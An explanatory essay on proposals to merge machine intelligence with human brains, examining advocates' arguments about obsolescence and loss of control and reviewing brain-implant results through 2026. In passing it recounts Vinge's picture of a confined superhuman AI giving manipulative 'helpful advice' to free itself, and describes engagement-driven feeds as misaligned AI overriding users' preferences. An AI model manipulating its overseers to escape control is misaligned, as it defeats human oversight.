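# Bonding Machine Intelligence to Human Brains, and Whether It Would Keep Humans from Becoming Obsolete

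## What would it mean to bond machine intelligence to a human brain?

Bonding means joining machine intelligence to a human brain by a lasting connection, so that machine processes work as part of the person's thinking. Advocates often call it "the merge" and propose it as a way for people to share in the power of advanced AI instead of being replaced by it. In their scenario, machines first become far more capable than people at science, planning and most other intellectual work. Engineers then connect those capabilities to human brains, at first through screens and speech and later perhaps through implants, until a person can use a machine's memory or reasoning much as she uses her own. A joined system is a human and an AI that work as one unit, whatever the connection between them. The inventor Ray Kurzweil, Elon Musk (who founded the brain-implant company Neuralink) and OpenAI's chief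 executive Sam Altman have each promoted some version of the idea.

### The singularity, superhuman AI and alignment

Bonding machine intelligence to human brains is a proposed response to the singularity, a predicted period in which machines improve themselves so fast that unaided humans can no longer follow or foresee events. In the 1960s, the statistician I. J. Good described how this could happen. He imagined a machine that far surpasses any person at every intellectual activity, including designing machines. Such a machine could design a better one, its successor could do the same, and human intelligence would fall far behind.

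The mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge popularized the term "singularity" in *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993), where he wrote that he would be surprised if greater-than-human intelligence arrived before 2005 or after 2030. He listed four ways it might come about: computers that "wake up", large networks that do so together with their users, improvements to human biology, and computer interfaces so intimate that their users could reasonably be called superhumanly intelligent. Bonding was therefore listed early on as a possible cause of the singularity, which is slightly at odds with its present role as protection against being left behind by one. Vinge's later wording, in *Talk for Accelerating Change 2005*, also leaves room for enhanced people, since he spoke of creativity and intellect "that surpasses present-day humans" without specifying whose.

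Superhuman AI here means AI that outperforms the best humans at nearly all intellectual work. Vinge distinguished a weak form, which is a mind like ours running much faster, from a strong form that is better in kind. He asked whether a dog's mind, run at very high speed for a thousand years of dog time, would ever arrive at a human insight. A person bonded to a weakly superhuman AI could presumably follow its reasoning, given enough time, but extra time might not help with a strongly superhuman one.

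An AI is aligned if it pursues what its users or humanity want. The notes to Brain Inspired's *BI 151 Steve Byrnes* (2022), a podcast interview with a physicist who turned to AI safety, define alignment as the AI doing "what we want it to do". Safety is the wider aim that the AI should not do something bad. Bonding concerns a machine's location rather than its goals, though it is easily confused with alignment. Some people hope that bonding will lead to alignment. Strad, a technology worker who wrote about the merge on the Effective Altruism Forum, suggests that an AI that is part of us would have motives more firmly tied to ours than programming could achieve, and adds that this is an intuition.

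### Five degrees of coupling

A brain-computer interface is a device that reads signals from the brain, writes signals into it, or both. Reading means recording the activity of neurons and using software to translate it into a command, such as a cursor movement. Writing means stimulating neurons so that the person perceives something, moves, or feels differently. Some forms of bonding don't need such a device, and the possibilities range from loose to complete.

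The loosest form of bonding is through a phone or a chatbot, where everything passes through eyes, ears, fingers and voice. Strad argues that the missing physical connection matters less than it seems, because a person with these tools can already do things that a person without them cannot. Musk similarly describes computers, phones and applications as a digital layer that people already have, in Futurism's *Here’s Everything You Need to Know about Elon Musk’s Human/AI Brain Merge*. Vinge thought in 1993 that a person with a PhD and a good workstation could probably get top marks on any existing written intelligence test. Still, the definition of bonding requires something lasting that works as part of a person's thinking, and most phone use, such as looking up a train time, falls short of that. It is harder to say whether the definition covers someone who has worked through every serious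 decision with the same AI assistant for ten years.

The next kind of bond is an implant that only reads signals from the brain. In April 2021 Neuralink released a video of a monkey named Pager playing the video game Pong through a device in its brain. Fortune describes this as a step towards letting people control computers by thought instead of by typing or moving a mouse. Pager sends commands through the implant but sees the results on a screen, like any other player. Even a slow link of this kind could be valuable. Vinge gave 100 bits per second as a useful speed for stroke patients who would otherwise have to pick their words from menus.

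An implant that both reads from and writes to the brain would let information travel in both directions between the brain and a computer. Fortune reports that Musk says Neuralink's device would eventually send information from a computer back into the brain, so the user would no longer need a screen. Writing already has a medical precedent in the cochlear implant, which sends signals in through the inner ear. Michael Chorost, whose books The New York Review of Books discusses, went deaf in 2001 and found his cochlear implant life-changing. The precedent is limited, however, because the cochlear implant uses a nerve that already carries sound, and no nerve is dedicated to carrying ideas.

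An exocortex, which no one has yet built, is computing hardware outside the brain that carries out part of a person's thinking. In an article on Neuralink's ambitions, the World Economic Forum (2017) describes something close to it, a "whole-brain interface" so smooth that users would experience it as another part of their own cortex. A two-way implant could instead be only a fast channel for trading messages with a separate machine. If the power failed in the middle of a thought, the user of such a channel could still finish the thought, but the user of an exocortex would lose it. An architect with an exocortex might simply see that a beam will fail, because the hardware would calculate the load and only the conclusion would reach her awareness.

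Gradual replacement is the most extreme form of bonding. A device takes over the job of one small piece of brain, the person carries on, and another device takes over the next piece, until no biological tissue remains. The word "bonding" fits less well by then, since there is no brain left for the machine to bond to. The result is an upload, a mind that runs on a computer. One could also try to create an upload by recording a brain's structure and running a simulation of it. In *How Might Artificial Intelligence Come About?*, the scientist and novelist David Brin treats brain emulation and the amplification of living people as separate routes to advanced AI. Gradual replacement is in effect a path from amplification to emulation. Brin considered emulated human brains terribly distant. As an example of work in progress, he cited OpenWorm, a project to simulate a nematode worm that has 302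 neurons, compared with tens of billions in a human.

How closely a machine is connected to a brain doesn't determine how powerful the machine is. A student using a chatbot has no implant, but she can draw on far more machine reasoning than Pager could with the implant that let him play Pong. A closer connection would improve the combined system only to the extent that the connection is what limits it.

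### The brain as a stack of layers

Advocates often explain the proposal by describing the brain as a stack of layers. In the version that Futurism attributes to Musk, the limbic system handles emotion, long-term memory and behavior, the cortex handles reasoning and planning, and a brain interface would add a digital layer to complement them. Fuller versions put an "old" or "reptilian" brain at the bottom. The picture appeals to people who hope to attach a machine because, if evolution put a thinking layer on top of a feeling one and the two work well together, adding another looks like the natural next step.

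The stack comes from the American neuroscientist Paul MacLean, who formulated it in 1959 and later named it the triune brain. He assigned instinct to structures inherited from reptiles, emotion and parental care to a limbic system that arose in early mammals, and language and reason to the neocortex. He compared the three to "interconnected biological computers", each with its own intelligence and memory. The astronomer Carl Sagan popularized the idea in *The Dragons of Eden*. The McGill Office for Science and Society's *You Do Not Have a Lizard Brain* mentions a study of 20 introductory psychology textbooks in which almost all of those that covered brain evolution still taught the model.

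*The Brain Is Adaptive Not Triune* (Steffen, Hedges and Matheson, 2022) gives two main reasons why neuroscientists reject the triune brain model. The first is that evolution did not stack new structures on old ones. All vertebrates share the same basic brain regions, and species differ mostly in the proportions. The paper compares this to an elephant's trunk, which is an altered snout and not a new organ added to one. The second is that brain structures are older than the model's labels imply. Lampreys, which are jawless fish, have a three-layered counterpart of the cortex, according to *The neural bases of vertebrate motor behaviour through the lens of evolution*. The basal ganglia, which MacLean counted as reptilian, occur in the earliest jawed fish, as Ben Thomas notes in Scientific American's *Revenge of the Lizard Brain*.

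Reptile brains also kept evolving after the reptile and mammal lineages split. *Molecular diversity and evolution of neuron types in the amniote brain* (2022), from Gilles Laurent's group, catalogues the cell types in the brain of a bearded dragon, a kind of lizard, and compares them with data from mice. The two animals share broad classes of neuron, but each class includes both conserved and divergent types. According to the Max Planck Society's summary, *Dragons and brain evolution*, reptiles and mammals each evolved their own neuron types and circuits from a common ancestral set.

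The second ground is that the supposed layers do not work independently. An emotional response involves the amygdala, the cortex and the brainstem. The hippocampus belongs to the traditional limbic system, yet it is best known for its role in memory, which is closer to cognition. Steffen and colleagues add that brain networks are always active to some degree and the balance among them changes, so no fear circuit lies dormant until something frightening happens. In one of MacLean's supporting experiments, a male monkey stopped threatening its own reflection after he removed the "reptilian" part of its brain. This shows that the behavior depends on that tissue, but it is poor evidence that the tissue was a separate brain.

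Engineers might still build a digital attachment to the brain, but the evolution of the cortex is not a precedent for it. The cortex and the older parts of the brain evolved together from shared ancestral structures, so how well they work together tells us little about how a separately built device would fare. The brain also has no separate top layer for reasoning to which a device could attach. A device meant to help with planning would have to exchange signals with networks that also serve memory and feeling.

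Even without the stack, part of the idea is right, because old systems do persist and new functions do build on them. *What can other animals tell us about human social cognition?* compares the result to an apartment building where electrical wiring runs along old hot-water pipes, which run through still older chimneys, and a fault in any of them can shut off the heat.

Steve Byrnes has proposed a more specific successor. Asterisk's *The Sweet Lesson of Neuroscience* explains his division of the brain into a learning part, which builds a model of the world from experience, and a steering part, which is mostly innate and supplies the rewards that shape what the first part learns. The steering part consists mainly of the hypothalamus and brainstem. Unlike MacLean, who placed the hippocampus and striatum in the lower layers, Byrnes groups them with the cortex in the learning part.

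The two parts also depend on each other. Suppose a researcher makes a mistake in front of a scientist she admires and feels ashamed. The steering part generates much of the feeling, but it has no concept of a scientist. Byrnes proposes that intermediate circuits connect learned ideas to innate drives by learning to predict the steering part's reactions from patterns in the learning part. The general scheme has some support. Fei Chen and colleagues found in 2023 that a disproportionate number of the mouse brain's cell types are in the hypothalamus, midbrain and brainstem, where one would expect variety if evolution had built many specific rules into those regions. The details remain far from validated, as Asterisk acknowledges.

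In *Intro to Brain-Like-AGI Safety*, Byrnes argues that all human desires, including compassion and the wish for justice, trace back to an innate reward function. If he is broadly right, where an added machine's goals come from matters more than which layer it forms. If the hardware merely extended the learning part of the brain, those desires might still guide the person's behavior. An AI with its own reward function would add a second source of goals.

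### Three meanings of "obsolete"

People who want bonding to save humans from obsolescence can mean different things by "obsolescence." Humans are economically obsolete when nothing they do is worth paying for because machines do it better and more cheaply. A machine that does better work but costs more than a worker leaves the worker a job. Vinge expected to see economic obsolescence coming well in advance, as automation took over higher and higher levels of work and only a shrinking elite could do productive labor.

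Loss of control is the state in which human choices no longer decide what happens. Vinge doubted that people could keep a superhuman machine confined. He asked readers to imagine being locked in a house by masters who think a million times more slowly than they do. Over years of their own time, he argued, they could surely devise "helpful advice" that would incidentally set them free. Loss of control need not be unpleasant. In the best future Vinge could describe, people who declined enhancement would be treated kindly and perhaps even appear to command godlike servants, though they could appear to do so without having any real control.

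Loss of the person is the outcome in which something survives the bonding, but not the person who entered it. Vinge's highest hope was that humans would become their own successors. But a mind that lives indefinitely has to keep growing or it will start to repeat itself, and Vinge wondered what fellow-feeling it could have with its earlier self once it had grown vastly larger.

A person could escape one of these and suffer another. For example, a fund manager might get an implant that connects her to a trading AI. Her returns beat those of her unaided rivals and her clients pay her well, so she is not economically obsolete. Her memories, friendships and temperament haven't changed. But the AI proposes several hundred trades an hour, each based on more reasoning than she could check in a week. She has approved every trade since she refused a few and lost money, so she no longer decides where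 the money goes.

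## Why do some people think bonding would keep humans from being left behind?

Advocates of bonding expect superhuman AI to arrive whatever anyone does, and they fear that people who stay separate from it will have no say in what happens. They hope that people whose thinking included the machine's would still have a say. The proposal to couple brains and computers is older than this hope and began as a plan for getting more work done.

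### From partnership to protection

The psychologist J. C. R. Licklider (1960), in *Man-Computer Symbiosis*, wanted people and computers to work together as closely as the fig tree and the insect that pollinates it, neither of which can live without the other. In 1957 he kept a record of his working hours and found that about 85 percent of his "thinking" time went on getting into a position to think. Once he needed to compare six sets of measurements of how well listeners understand speech against noise, but no two experimenters had measured the noise in the same way. He spent several hours converting the figures, then saw what he needed to know in a few seconds. A computer could do this kind of preparation and leave him to interpret the results. The record covers only Licklider, who admitted that he might not be typical.

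Licklider did not expect the partnership to last. He thought machines might eventually outdo the brain at most of what it does, and he was willing to concede that they would dominate in the distant future. Until then, people and machines would work together, with people setting the goals "at least in the early years". A study group on the Air Force's research problems had estimated that machines would not do much militarily significant thinking alone before 1980. Licklider calculated that this left about five years to develop the partnership and 15 years to use it, though he added that the 15 "may be 10 or 500".

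Licklider also saw that in some large computer centers of his day, the operators mainly did jobs that engineers had tried and failed to automate. He did not consider this a partnership. His paper therefore gives a good reason to work closely with computers, but it doesn't support the idea that doing so would protect anyone from obsolescence for long.

Vinge counted close human-computer interfaces among the possible causes of the singularity. He thought amplifying human intelligence was probably a much easier way to create superhuman minds than building an AI from nothing, because in humans evolution had already solved the hardest problems. Some of his suggestions were modest, such as letting teams of people and computers enter chess tournaments and designing decision-support programs that take guidance from their users as well as giving it.

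Vinge had hoped that bonding would also be safer, but concluded that he could not promise it. Amplifying individuals "creates a rather sinister elite", he wrote, and humans evolved to see competition as a matter of life and death. A mind built from scratch might be kinder than an amplified human. The human may therefore be the dangerous part of a bonded system, which is a problem for anyone who values bonding because it keeps a human involved.

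In *Comments on Vinge's Singularity*, David Brin disliked the version in which a single great mind absorbs everyone. He preferred the one in his novel *Earth*, where people remain individuals while adding to "a new layer of planetary consciousness". Everyone shares that layer, whereas the digital layer Musk describes belongs to one brain.

Kurzweil built an optimistic forecast on the idea. *Machines of Loving Grace* (2025), a critical chapter on his work, quotes him as promising 20,000 years' worth of progress in the 21st century and people who are funnier and better at music. The Week's *Get ready for Singularity* describes his view that a brain connected to a computer could answer a question before its owner knew to ask it. In *When the Singularity is More Than a Literary Device*, an interview with Kurzweil, the novelist Cory Doctorow writes that chips keep getting cheaper and faster, so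 if human thought ran on them, progress would double every 18 months, then every 12, and eventually every five seconds.

But the speedup applies only to the part of the thinking that runs on chips. If a machine had instantly done the preparation that Licklider recorded as 85 percent of his work, he would have finished between six and seven times as fast. A better machine could have sped him up further only by taking over some of the remaining 15 percent, which he regarded as real thinking.

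### Musk: the connection is too slow

Musk argues for Neuralink on the grounds that the connection between the brain and its digital layer of phones and computers is too slow. A radiologist might notice something odd about a scan in half a second and then need a minute to type a question about it. If she could ask the question as fast as she thought of it, she and the software might come much closer to working as one.

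Bonding could keep humans from being left behind only if the connection between brain and machine is what limits the joined system. Licklider similarly described people as "noisy, narrow-band devices" whose nervous systems nevertheless run a great many channels at once. A lot goes on inside the head, and little of it gets out. That is a fair description of typing, but it doesn't show whether the brain could use a faster channel.

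Vinge guessed that a link into the optic nerve might carry about a million bits per second after allowing for errors, which is ten thousand times the rate he thought useful for stroke patients. To build one, engineers would first need to know the fine structure of the visual system and then place an enormous web of electrodes with great precision.

Even that link would use a path that the brain already uses for sight. Vinge thought adding a new path would be vastly harder, and he was sure that putting a grid of receivers into a fully formed brain would not work. He proposed placing the grid while an embryo's brain was still forming, and trying this in animals first. If he was right, the fastest connections would go to people who have not been born yet, and adults who worry about being left behind would get slower ones.

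### Altman: one team

In 2017 Altman, in *The Merge*, gave a reason that doesn't depend on the speed of the connection. If two species both want to be dominant and only one can be, they will come into conflict. Everyone should therefore want "one team", whose members all care about each other's well-being, and he thought a merge was probably the best case available. The alternative he offered was that humans serve as the "biological bootloader" for digital intelligence and then fade away. (A bootloader is the small program that starts a computer, loads the main system and has nothing further to do.)

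He defined the merge loosely enough that it could mean electrodes in the brain or everybody becoming close friends with a chatbot. He thought it had already begun, because phones direct what people do and social media feeds determine how they feel.

The argument assumes that a separate AI would want dominance, and that joining it to people would make the two sides want the same things. Altman asserts the first assumption without arguing for it, and an aligned AI would not be a rival even if it stayed separate from people. His own evidence casts doubt on the second. In *The Gentle Singularity*, Altman (2025) uses social media feeds again, this time as an example of misaligned AI, because they exploit something in the brain that overrides people's long-term preferences. If he was right both times, people have already begun to merge with a machine that does not share their goals.

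By 2025 the merge had also become less important in Altman's thinking. He wrote that "the merge happens slowly" and that true high-bandwidth brain-computer interfaces might arrive in 2035. He expected many people to go on living much as before, while some would decide to "plug in". He recommended solving alignment first, then making superintelligence cheap and widely available. Neither step needs an implant, though Altman has kept an interest in implants through the company Merge Labs, which The Debrief has covered. If only some people plug in, it is hard to see how there could be one team, because there would be enhanced people, unenhanced people and any AIs that still ran on their own. Vinge's worry about an elite would apply to the enhanced people.

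Altman also wrote in his 2017 post that the process probably cannot be stopped. The Foundation for American Innovation's *The Merge We're Not Ready For* objects to such descriptions of the near future as fate, and to the assumption that whatever comes must come for everyone. Altman's post is also in some tension with itself, because it ends by asking for worldwide coordination. A world that could coordinate on how to merge might also be able to coordinate on other things, such as how fast to build the machines.

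### Buterin: human superintelligence

In his late 2023 essay "My techno-optimism", Vitalik Buterin, who created the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, argued that humanity is in danger if it stands still and also if it takes the wrong path. He mostly recommended speeding up technologies that favor defense over attack, such as air filters against epidemics and better protection against hacking, but he also recommended brain-computer interfaces. He argued that people who use tools with their hands could not compete with an AI that thinks a thousand times faster than they do, and that an interface could cut the time each exchange between person and machine takes from seconds to milliseconds.

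Suppose a person takes five seconds to read a message and answer it. In that time, an AI that thinks a thousand times faster can do the equivalent of about 83 minutes of human thought. If the exchange took five milliseconds, the AI would wait the equivalent of five seconds, an ordinary pause in a conversation. But the five milliseconds cover only the sending and receiving. If the person needs a minute to decide, the AI still waits the equivalent of nearly 17 hours.

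Licklider faced a version of this problem too, since the computers of 1960 were already too fast and too costly to serve one person at a time. He proposed sharing each machine among many users so that none of its time was wasted. Sharing works when the machine is a tool that sits idle between instructions, but it would not help someone who has to keep up with the machine.

Buterin gave a fuller argument in an interview with Rob Wiblin of the careers organization 80,000 Hours. He argued that AIs will end up far ahead of humans because humans improve slowly and AIs improve quickly. Even if the AIs do not kill everyone and no government uses them to set up a tyranny, they would be so much smarter than people that people would have almost no agency and would effectively be pets. Competition would make this worse, since the side most willing to hand its decisions to the machines would win. Buterin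 concluded that if superintelligence is going to run the world in any case, people who want to keep their agency should want it to be human superintelligence. He said he could be totally wrong about how to get there, and suggested exploring about ten paths at once. Hyperdimensional's *Humanity's Next Leap* similarly concludes that people will need a faster fusion of man and machine to keep their collective grasp on the world.

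The argument for bonding depends on the assumption that a superintelligence that includes a human could compete with one that doesn't. Wiblin doubted this. He said that nobody who wanted to get from New York to London as fast as possible would build a plane around a bird and have the bird do some of the flying, because the bird would only slow it down. A human brain, which did not evolve to work with machines, might slow an AI down in the same way. If so, the pressures that push companies and countries to adopt AI would also push them to drop the human, unless someone could ban AIs that work alone, which Wiblin thought would be very hard.

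Buterin replied that flight is an easy task to specify, and that engineers can make much progress on it without knowing anything about society. Success in the human world often depends on politics, and the economist Robin Hanson has argued that humans evolved their intelligence largely to outmaneuver each other. People may therefore contribute something that is hard to replace. Buterin added that developers already build the airplane around the bird, in a sense, because they train AIs on vast amounts of human-made text and video.

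The point about training data seems to me weaker than the point about politics, because it cuts both ways.

It shows that human knowledge went into the machine, after which the machine may no longer need a living person. Buterin granted that competition might win in the end. He mentioned Hanson's *The Age of Em*, which imagines an economy of uploads who copy themselves until each earns barely enough to pay for its own computation. He feared that such an economy might favor less and less conscious minds. If he lived in that world, he said, his first instinct might be to board a spacecraft and leave at 99 percent of the speed of light.

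Wiblin also thought that interfaces would come too late, because dangerous AI might be five or ten years away and interfaces would probably take longer. Buterin did not respond to this directly, but elsewhere in the interview he made a more political case for starting anyway. Delaying AI only gives people more time, so they need something to do with it, and work on interfaces seemed to him much less likely to end badly than a race to build what he called a silicon god. A large interface industry would also have investors with a financial motive to argue that AI separate from humans is the dangerous kind, which could be useful even if no one ever merged with AI.

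Finally, Wiblin and Buterin disagreed about whether being a pet is so bad. Wiblin had enjoyed his childhood, when adults he did not understand kept him safe and let him play, and he could imagine enjoying something like it again. Buterin answered that many people clearly prefer a harder life in which they matter, citing people with tens of millions of dollars who don't retire. Wiblin suspected that such people get most of the news coverage while others live quietly with their families. Neither had survey data, but Wiblin noted that a minority who felt strongly could be enough to drive the project forward.

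### Sutskever: a participant, or someone who reads the reports

Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of the company Safe Superintelligence, discussed the long-term future with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in November 2025, in *We're moving from the age of scaling to the age of research*. He hoped first for AI that cares about sentient life. If the first several very powerful systems cared about it, he thought, things could go well for quite some time, perhaps with a high income for everyone. But political arrangements don't last forever, and he came to bonding by asking what could remain stable after the first ones failed.

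One proposed way to keep people from being left behind is to give each person an AI that does what she wants. It would earn money for her, argue for her interests in politics and send her short reports, which she would approve. Sutskever objects that she would no longer be a participant, which he called a precarious place to be. Her income and political voice would depend on an agent whose work she no longer follows.

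He then offered a solution that he said he did not like, though he did not explain why. People could become part AI, with "some kind of Neuralink++". Everything the AI understood would pass to the person, and she would be fully involved in any situation the AI was in. He still ended by saying that he thought this was the answer to the long-run problem.

The argument for bonding depends on whether a machine can pass its whole understanding to a person, and whether a person who understands a decision thereby takes part in it. A student can receive a long proof by email and understand none of it. To understand it, she has to connect it to things she already knows, and a faster link would only deliver the proof sooner. Sutskever's solution therefore seems to require something like an exocortex, not just a fast channel to a separate AI.

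A person can also understand a decision without having any say in it. A passenger who is a trained pilot, for example, may know exactly why the captain has turned north but have no control over the course. The fund manager with the trading implant would be better off if she understood all of her AI's trades, but she would still be under pressure to approve them as long as refusing cost her money.

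Sutskever's argument is stronger than Buterin's in one respect, because it doesn't require a person joined to an AI to outthink every other AI. Her brain would make the pair slower than an AI working alone. But if the most powerful AIs already cared about people, she wouldn't have to compete with them and could still have a part in her own affairs.

### The argument in six premises

The four arguments differ in emphasis, and each leaves some steps unstated. Put together, the reasoning runs roughly as follows:

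1. Machines will come to outperform the best humans at nearly all intellectual work, and nobody will prevent it.
2. People who remain separate from those machines will lose their livelihoods, their control over events, or both.
3. Engineers can build a connection that makes a machine's abilities part of a person's own thinking.
4. Enough people can have that connection before the losses become permanent.
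5. A joined system can hold its own against an AI that works alone.
6. The person who enters the connection survives it, and her choices direct what the joined system does.

If all six premises are true, bonding would keep people from being left behind. The full conclusion needs every one of them, so it is less certain than any single premise. If each premise had an 80 percent chance of being true given those above it, the chance that all six are true would be only about one in four. Nobody has measured these probabilities, so the 80 percent is only an illustration.

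The evidence on premise 1 comes from tests of AI systems, and dated forecasts have been a poor substitute. Vinge's window for greater-than-human intelligence runs until 2030. Buterin told Wiblin that AI had advanced more slowly over the previous year than many people expected. Sutskever thought in 2025 that current methods would make some progress and then peter out, and he expected an AI that learns as well as a human, and then becomes superhuman, in five to 20 years. Buterin and Sutskever spoke before the systems of 2026 existed, so their remarks are weak grounds for expecting slow progress now. The claim that nobody will prevent superhuman AI is political. Vinge defended it by arguing that any country that forbids such advances merely lets another get them first. Sutskever was less fatalistic and said it would help if someone could cap the power of the strongest systems, though he did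 not know how.

Altman himself doubts the strong version of the economic half of premise 2, which concerns employment and wages. In *The Gentle Singularity* he expects whole classes of jobs to disappear and people to find new ones, partly because humans care about other humans and not very much about machines. A nurse or a musician might keep her job for that reason even if a machine could do it better. But her job would not give her any control over what the machines did, so this does not answer Buterin or Sutskever.

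For premise 3, the most useful evidence would be an implant that gives a healthy person a new ability. Devices that restore lost speech or movement show that a connection can work, but they bring patients closer to what other people can already do. Premise 4 depends on timing. Sutskever's range runs from about 2030 to 2045, and Altman's tentative guess for high-bandwidth interfaces is 2035, which would be soon enough only for the later part of that range. Altman was also guessing when the technology might exist, and surgeons would still have to implant it in a large number of people.

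Vinge's chess teams suggest that the right test of premise 5 is to compare a person working with an AI to the same AI working alone. Comparing that person to an unaided person shows only that the AI is useful. The human may add something because, according to Sutskever, AI models generalize dramatically worse than people. He compared them to a student who has practiced competitive programming for 10,000 hours and wins contests, but will probably have a less successful career than a talented classmate who practiced for 100. This advantage would last only until AI models generalize as well as people, which Sutskever's own company is trying to achieve.

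Premise 6 is partly a philosophical question, but people who already rely heavily on software provide some evidence about whether the person or the software would be in control. Altman, for example, wrote in 2017 that he had a very hard time resisting what the algorithms wanted him to do, and that he had become extremely addicted to the internet before he made a real effort to stop. He had this trouble even though he had no implant and could put his phone down.

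## What can brain interfaces do now, and could they be ready in time?

Brain implants now let some people who have lost their speech talk at roughly half the normal speed, and let people with paralyzed hands move a cursor about as well as others do with a mouse. Nobody has yet used one to make a healthy person think better. AI has improved much faster, so unless the slowest forecasts are right, superhuman AI will probably arrive before any implant that would let people share in its intelligence.

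### From firing neurons to words

When a neuron fires, it produces a brief electrical pulse that a nearby electrode can detect. Surgeons usually put the electrodes in the motor cortex, the part of the brain that controls movement, because paralysis often leaves it working. A woman paralyzed by a broken neck can still try to bend her finger, and the attempt produces a pattern of firing, although the command never reaches her hand. An implant bypasses the injury by recording the pattern in the brain, according to *A Personalized and Adaptable User Interface* (2026).

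Software called a decoder turns the pattern of brain activity into a movement, a letter or a word. To train it, researchers ask the user to attempt chosen sentences or movements, and adjust the decoder until its output matches what the user was asked to attempt. Brown University's *Brain computer interface enables rapid communication for two people with paralysis* (2026) describes a typing system from BrainGate, a group of university and hospital researchers. The user looks at an ordinary keyboard on a screen, where each letter corresponds to one finger and one position (up, down or curled). She tries to make the movement for a letter, and the decoder estimates which letter she meant. The two people who tested the system needed as few as 30 sentences to calibrate it.

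A language model then corrects the output. Suppose the neural firing fits "bed" and "bad" about equally well. If the user has just said "I want to go to", the model picks "bed". Because it favors likely words, it can produce the wrong one when she wants to say something unusual. The model helps her express a thought she already has.

Recordings also drift over time, so a decoder trained on Monday may be less accurate by Friday. Neuralink says it has reduced this problem by training a model on more than 50,000 hours of recordings from its trial participants. In an October 2026 post, reproduced in a Kannada-language article by ETV Bharat (2026), the company reported that some users had cut calibration from ten minutes a day to ten minutes a week.

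### Speech, typing and cursor control

The most thorough evidence on speech comes from Casey Harrell, who uses a brain implant at home. He has amyotrophic lateral sclerosis (ALS), a disease that gradually paralyzes the muscles, and by July 2023 he could no longer speak to his four-year-old daughter, according to Scientific American's *Brain-to-Speech Tech Good Enough for Everyday Use Debuts in a Man*. Card, Singer-Clark and colleagues followed his use of the implant for almost two years in *Long-term independent use of an intracortical brain–computer interface* (2026). When he tries to talk, the words appear on a screen and a synthetic copy of his old voice reads them out. Researchers set up the system for the first 280 days, and his caregivers did so afterward, according to NIH's *Brain-computer device helps man speak* (2026).

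Harrell used the implant for more than 3,800 hours and produced 183,060 sentences at an average of 56 words per minute. Nature Asia's *Brain implant restores communication independence at home* (2026) reports word accuracy of over 99 percent in structured tests. In everyday conversation, however, Harrell rated 79 percent of his sentences as correct or mostly correct and corrected another 13 percent. Nature Asia presumably added these figures to get its total of 92 percent.

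Neuralink announced a faster result in October 2026. One participant with ALS reached 75 words per minute in the first week, with a word error rate of 5.8 percent. The company has not published a peer-reviewed paper or said what kind of test it used, as 凤凰网's *马斯克旗下脑机公司Neuralink新突破* (2026) points out. Outsiders don't know whether 75 is a peak or an average, according to 江流川 (2026), in *让渐冻症患者开口的马斯克，还不是第一名*. The speed is believable, because a team at the University of California, San Francisco (UCSF) reached 78 words per minute in 2023. But results from the first week are weak evidence of how well the implant will work in its second year.

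Typing by attempted finger movements is slower. One of BrainGate's two participants, who had a spinal cord injury, reached 22 words per minute with a word error rate of 1.6 percent, and the other, who had ALS, was slower, according to Scientific American's *Brain implant allows people who are paralyzed to type using their thoughts*. Neuralink claims up to 40 words per minute for a similar method, according to Tesla North's *From Paralysis to Neuroscience* (2026), and aims to reach 140, a conversational pace, in its speech trial.

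Researchers score cursor control in bits per second, which combines how quickly and how accurately a user selects targets. Neuralink says an able-bodied person using a mouse scores 8 to 10. Noland Arbaugh, who in January 2024 became the first person to receive the company's implant, had reached 9.51 by that July, according to *How does Neuralink measure the performance of its interface?*, an article on the fan site ElonX. In October 2026 the company claimed a record of 11.32 and said this beat most able-bodied people, but no outsider has verified that comparison. A peer-reviewed paper, *Speech motor cortex enables BCI cursor control and click*, reports a much lower score of 2.90, but from a man whose electrodes were in a speech area of the brain.

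| Year | Task and group | People | Speed | Word error rate | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | Speech, Stanford | 1 | 62 words per minute | 23.8% | 江流川 |
| 2023 | Speech, UCSF | 1 | 78 words per minute | not given | 江流川 |
| 2024 | Cursor, Neuralink | 1 | 9.51 bits per second | – | ElonX |
| 2025 | Cursor, BrainGate | 1 | 2.90 bits per second | – | *Speech motor cortex enables BCI cursor control and click* |
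| 2026 | Typing, BrainGate | 2 | 22 words per minute (best) | 1.6% | Brown University |
| 2026 | Typing, Neuralink | several | up to 40 words per minute | not given | Tesla North |
| 2026 | Speech, Davis | 1 | 56 words per minute (average) | under 1% in structured tests | Nature Asia |
| 2026 | Speech, Neuralink | 1 | 75 words per minute (first week) | 5.8% | 凤凰网 |
| 2026 | Cursor, Neuralink | 1 | 11.32 bits per second | – | ETV Bharat |

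Between 2023 and 2026, speech implants became much more accurate but no faster. Stanford's system got almost a quarter of its words wrong, while Neuralink reports an error rate about one-fourth as high with a vocabulary of the same size. Harrell uses his implant daily at home without a researcher present, which is probably the most important advance for patients. This matters less for bonding because he uses the implant to say things he could already think.

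### Writing to the brain

Writing to the brain is much less advanced than reading from it. An exocortex would need both, because a machine that could only read from the brain would have to convey its conclusions through the person's eyes and ears.

Neuralink is developing an implant called Blindsight to give blind people sight. Clubic's *Elon Musk promet de rendre la vue aux aveugles* explains that a camera's images are converted into electrical pulses, which tiny electrodes deliver directly to the visual cortex at the back of the brain. Musk says this will let even people born blind see. In March 2025 he promised a first human implant by the end of that year, but Neuralink has not yet put Blindsight in a person and has published results only from monkeys. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) gave it "breakthrough device" status in 2024, which speeds up review but does not permit a human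 trial.

Research on touch has gone further. In a 2021 paper in *Science*, Sharlene Flesher and colleagues described a paralyzed man who controlled a robotic arm through one set of electrodes and felt its grip through another, which stimulated the part of his cortex that handles touch. With the added sensation, his median time on a set of grasping tasks fell from about 21 seconds to about 10. The sensation told him only where and how hard the hand was pressing, but even that much information made the signals from his brain much more useful for controlling the arm, which is encouraging for advocates of bonding.

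The closest anyone has come to improving thought is probably a 2018 memory experiment by Robert Hampson and colleagues. They recorded the firing patterns that accompanied successful remembering in epilepsy patients who already had electrodes in the hippocampus. When they used those patterns to stimulate the same area during later tests, the patients' scores rose by about a third. The stimulation helped patients store pictures they had just seen, but no one knows how to put a picture, a fact or a skill directly into someone's head.

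No implant has made a healthy person think better. The trials described above weren't designed to test whether one could, and their participants had paralysis, ALS or epilepsy. Neuralink's cursor record may exceed what most people manage with a mouse, but pointing slightly faster doesn't improve a person's reasoning. There is still no direct evidence for premise 3, that engineers can make a machine's abilities part of a person's own thinking.

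### Neuralink's trials

Neuralink had implanted its device in three people by the end of 2024, 12 by September 2025 and 21 by January 2026. In November 2026 it reported more than 30. Musk had forecast about a thousand by 2026.

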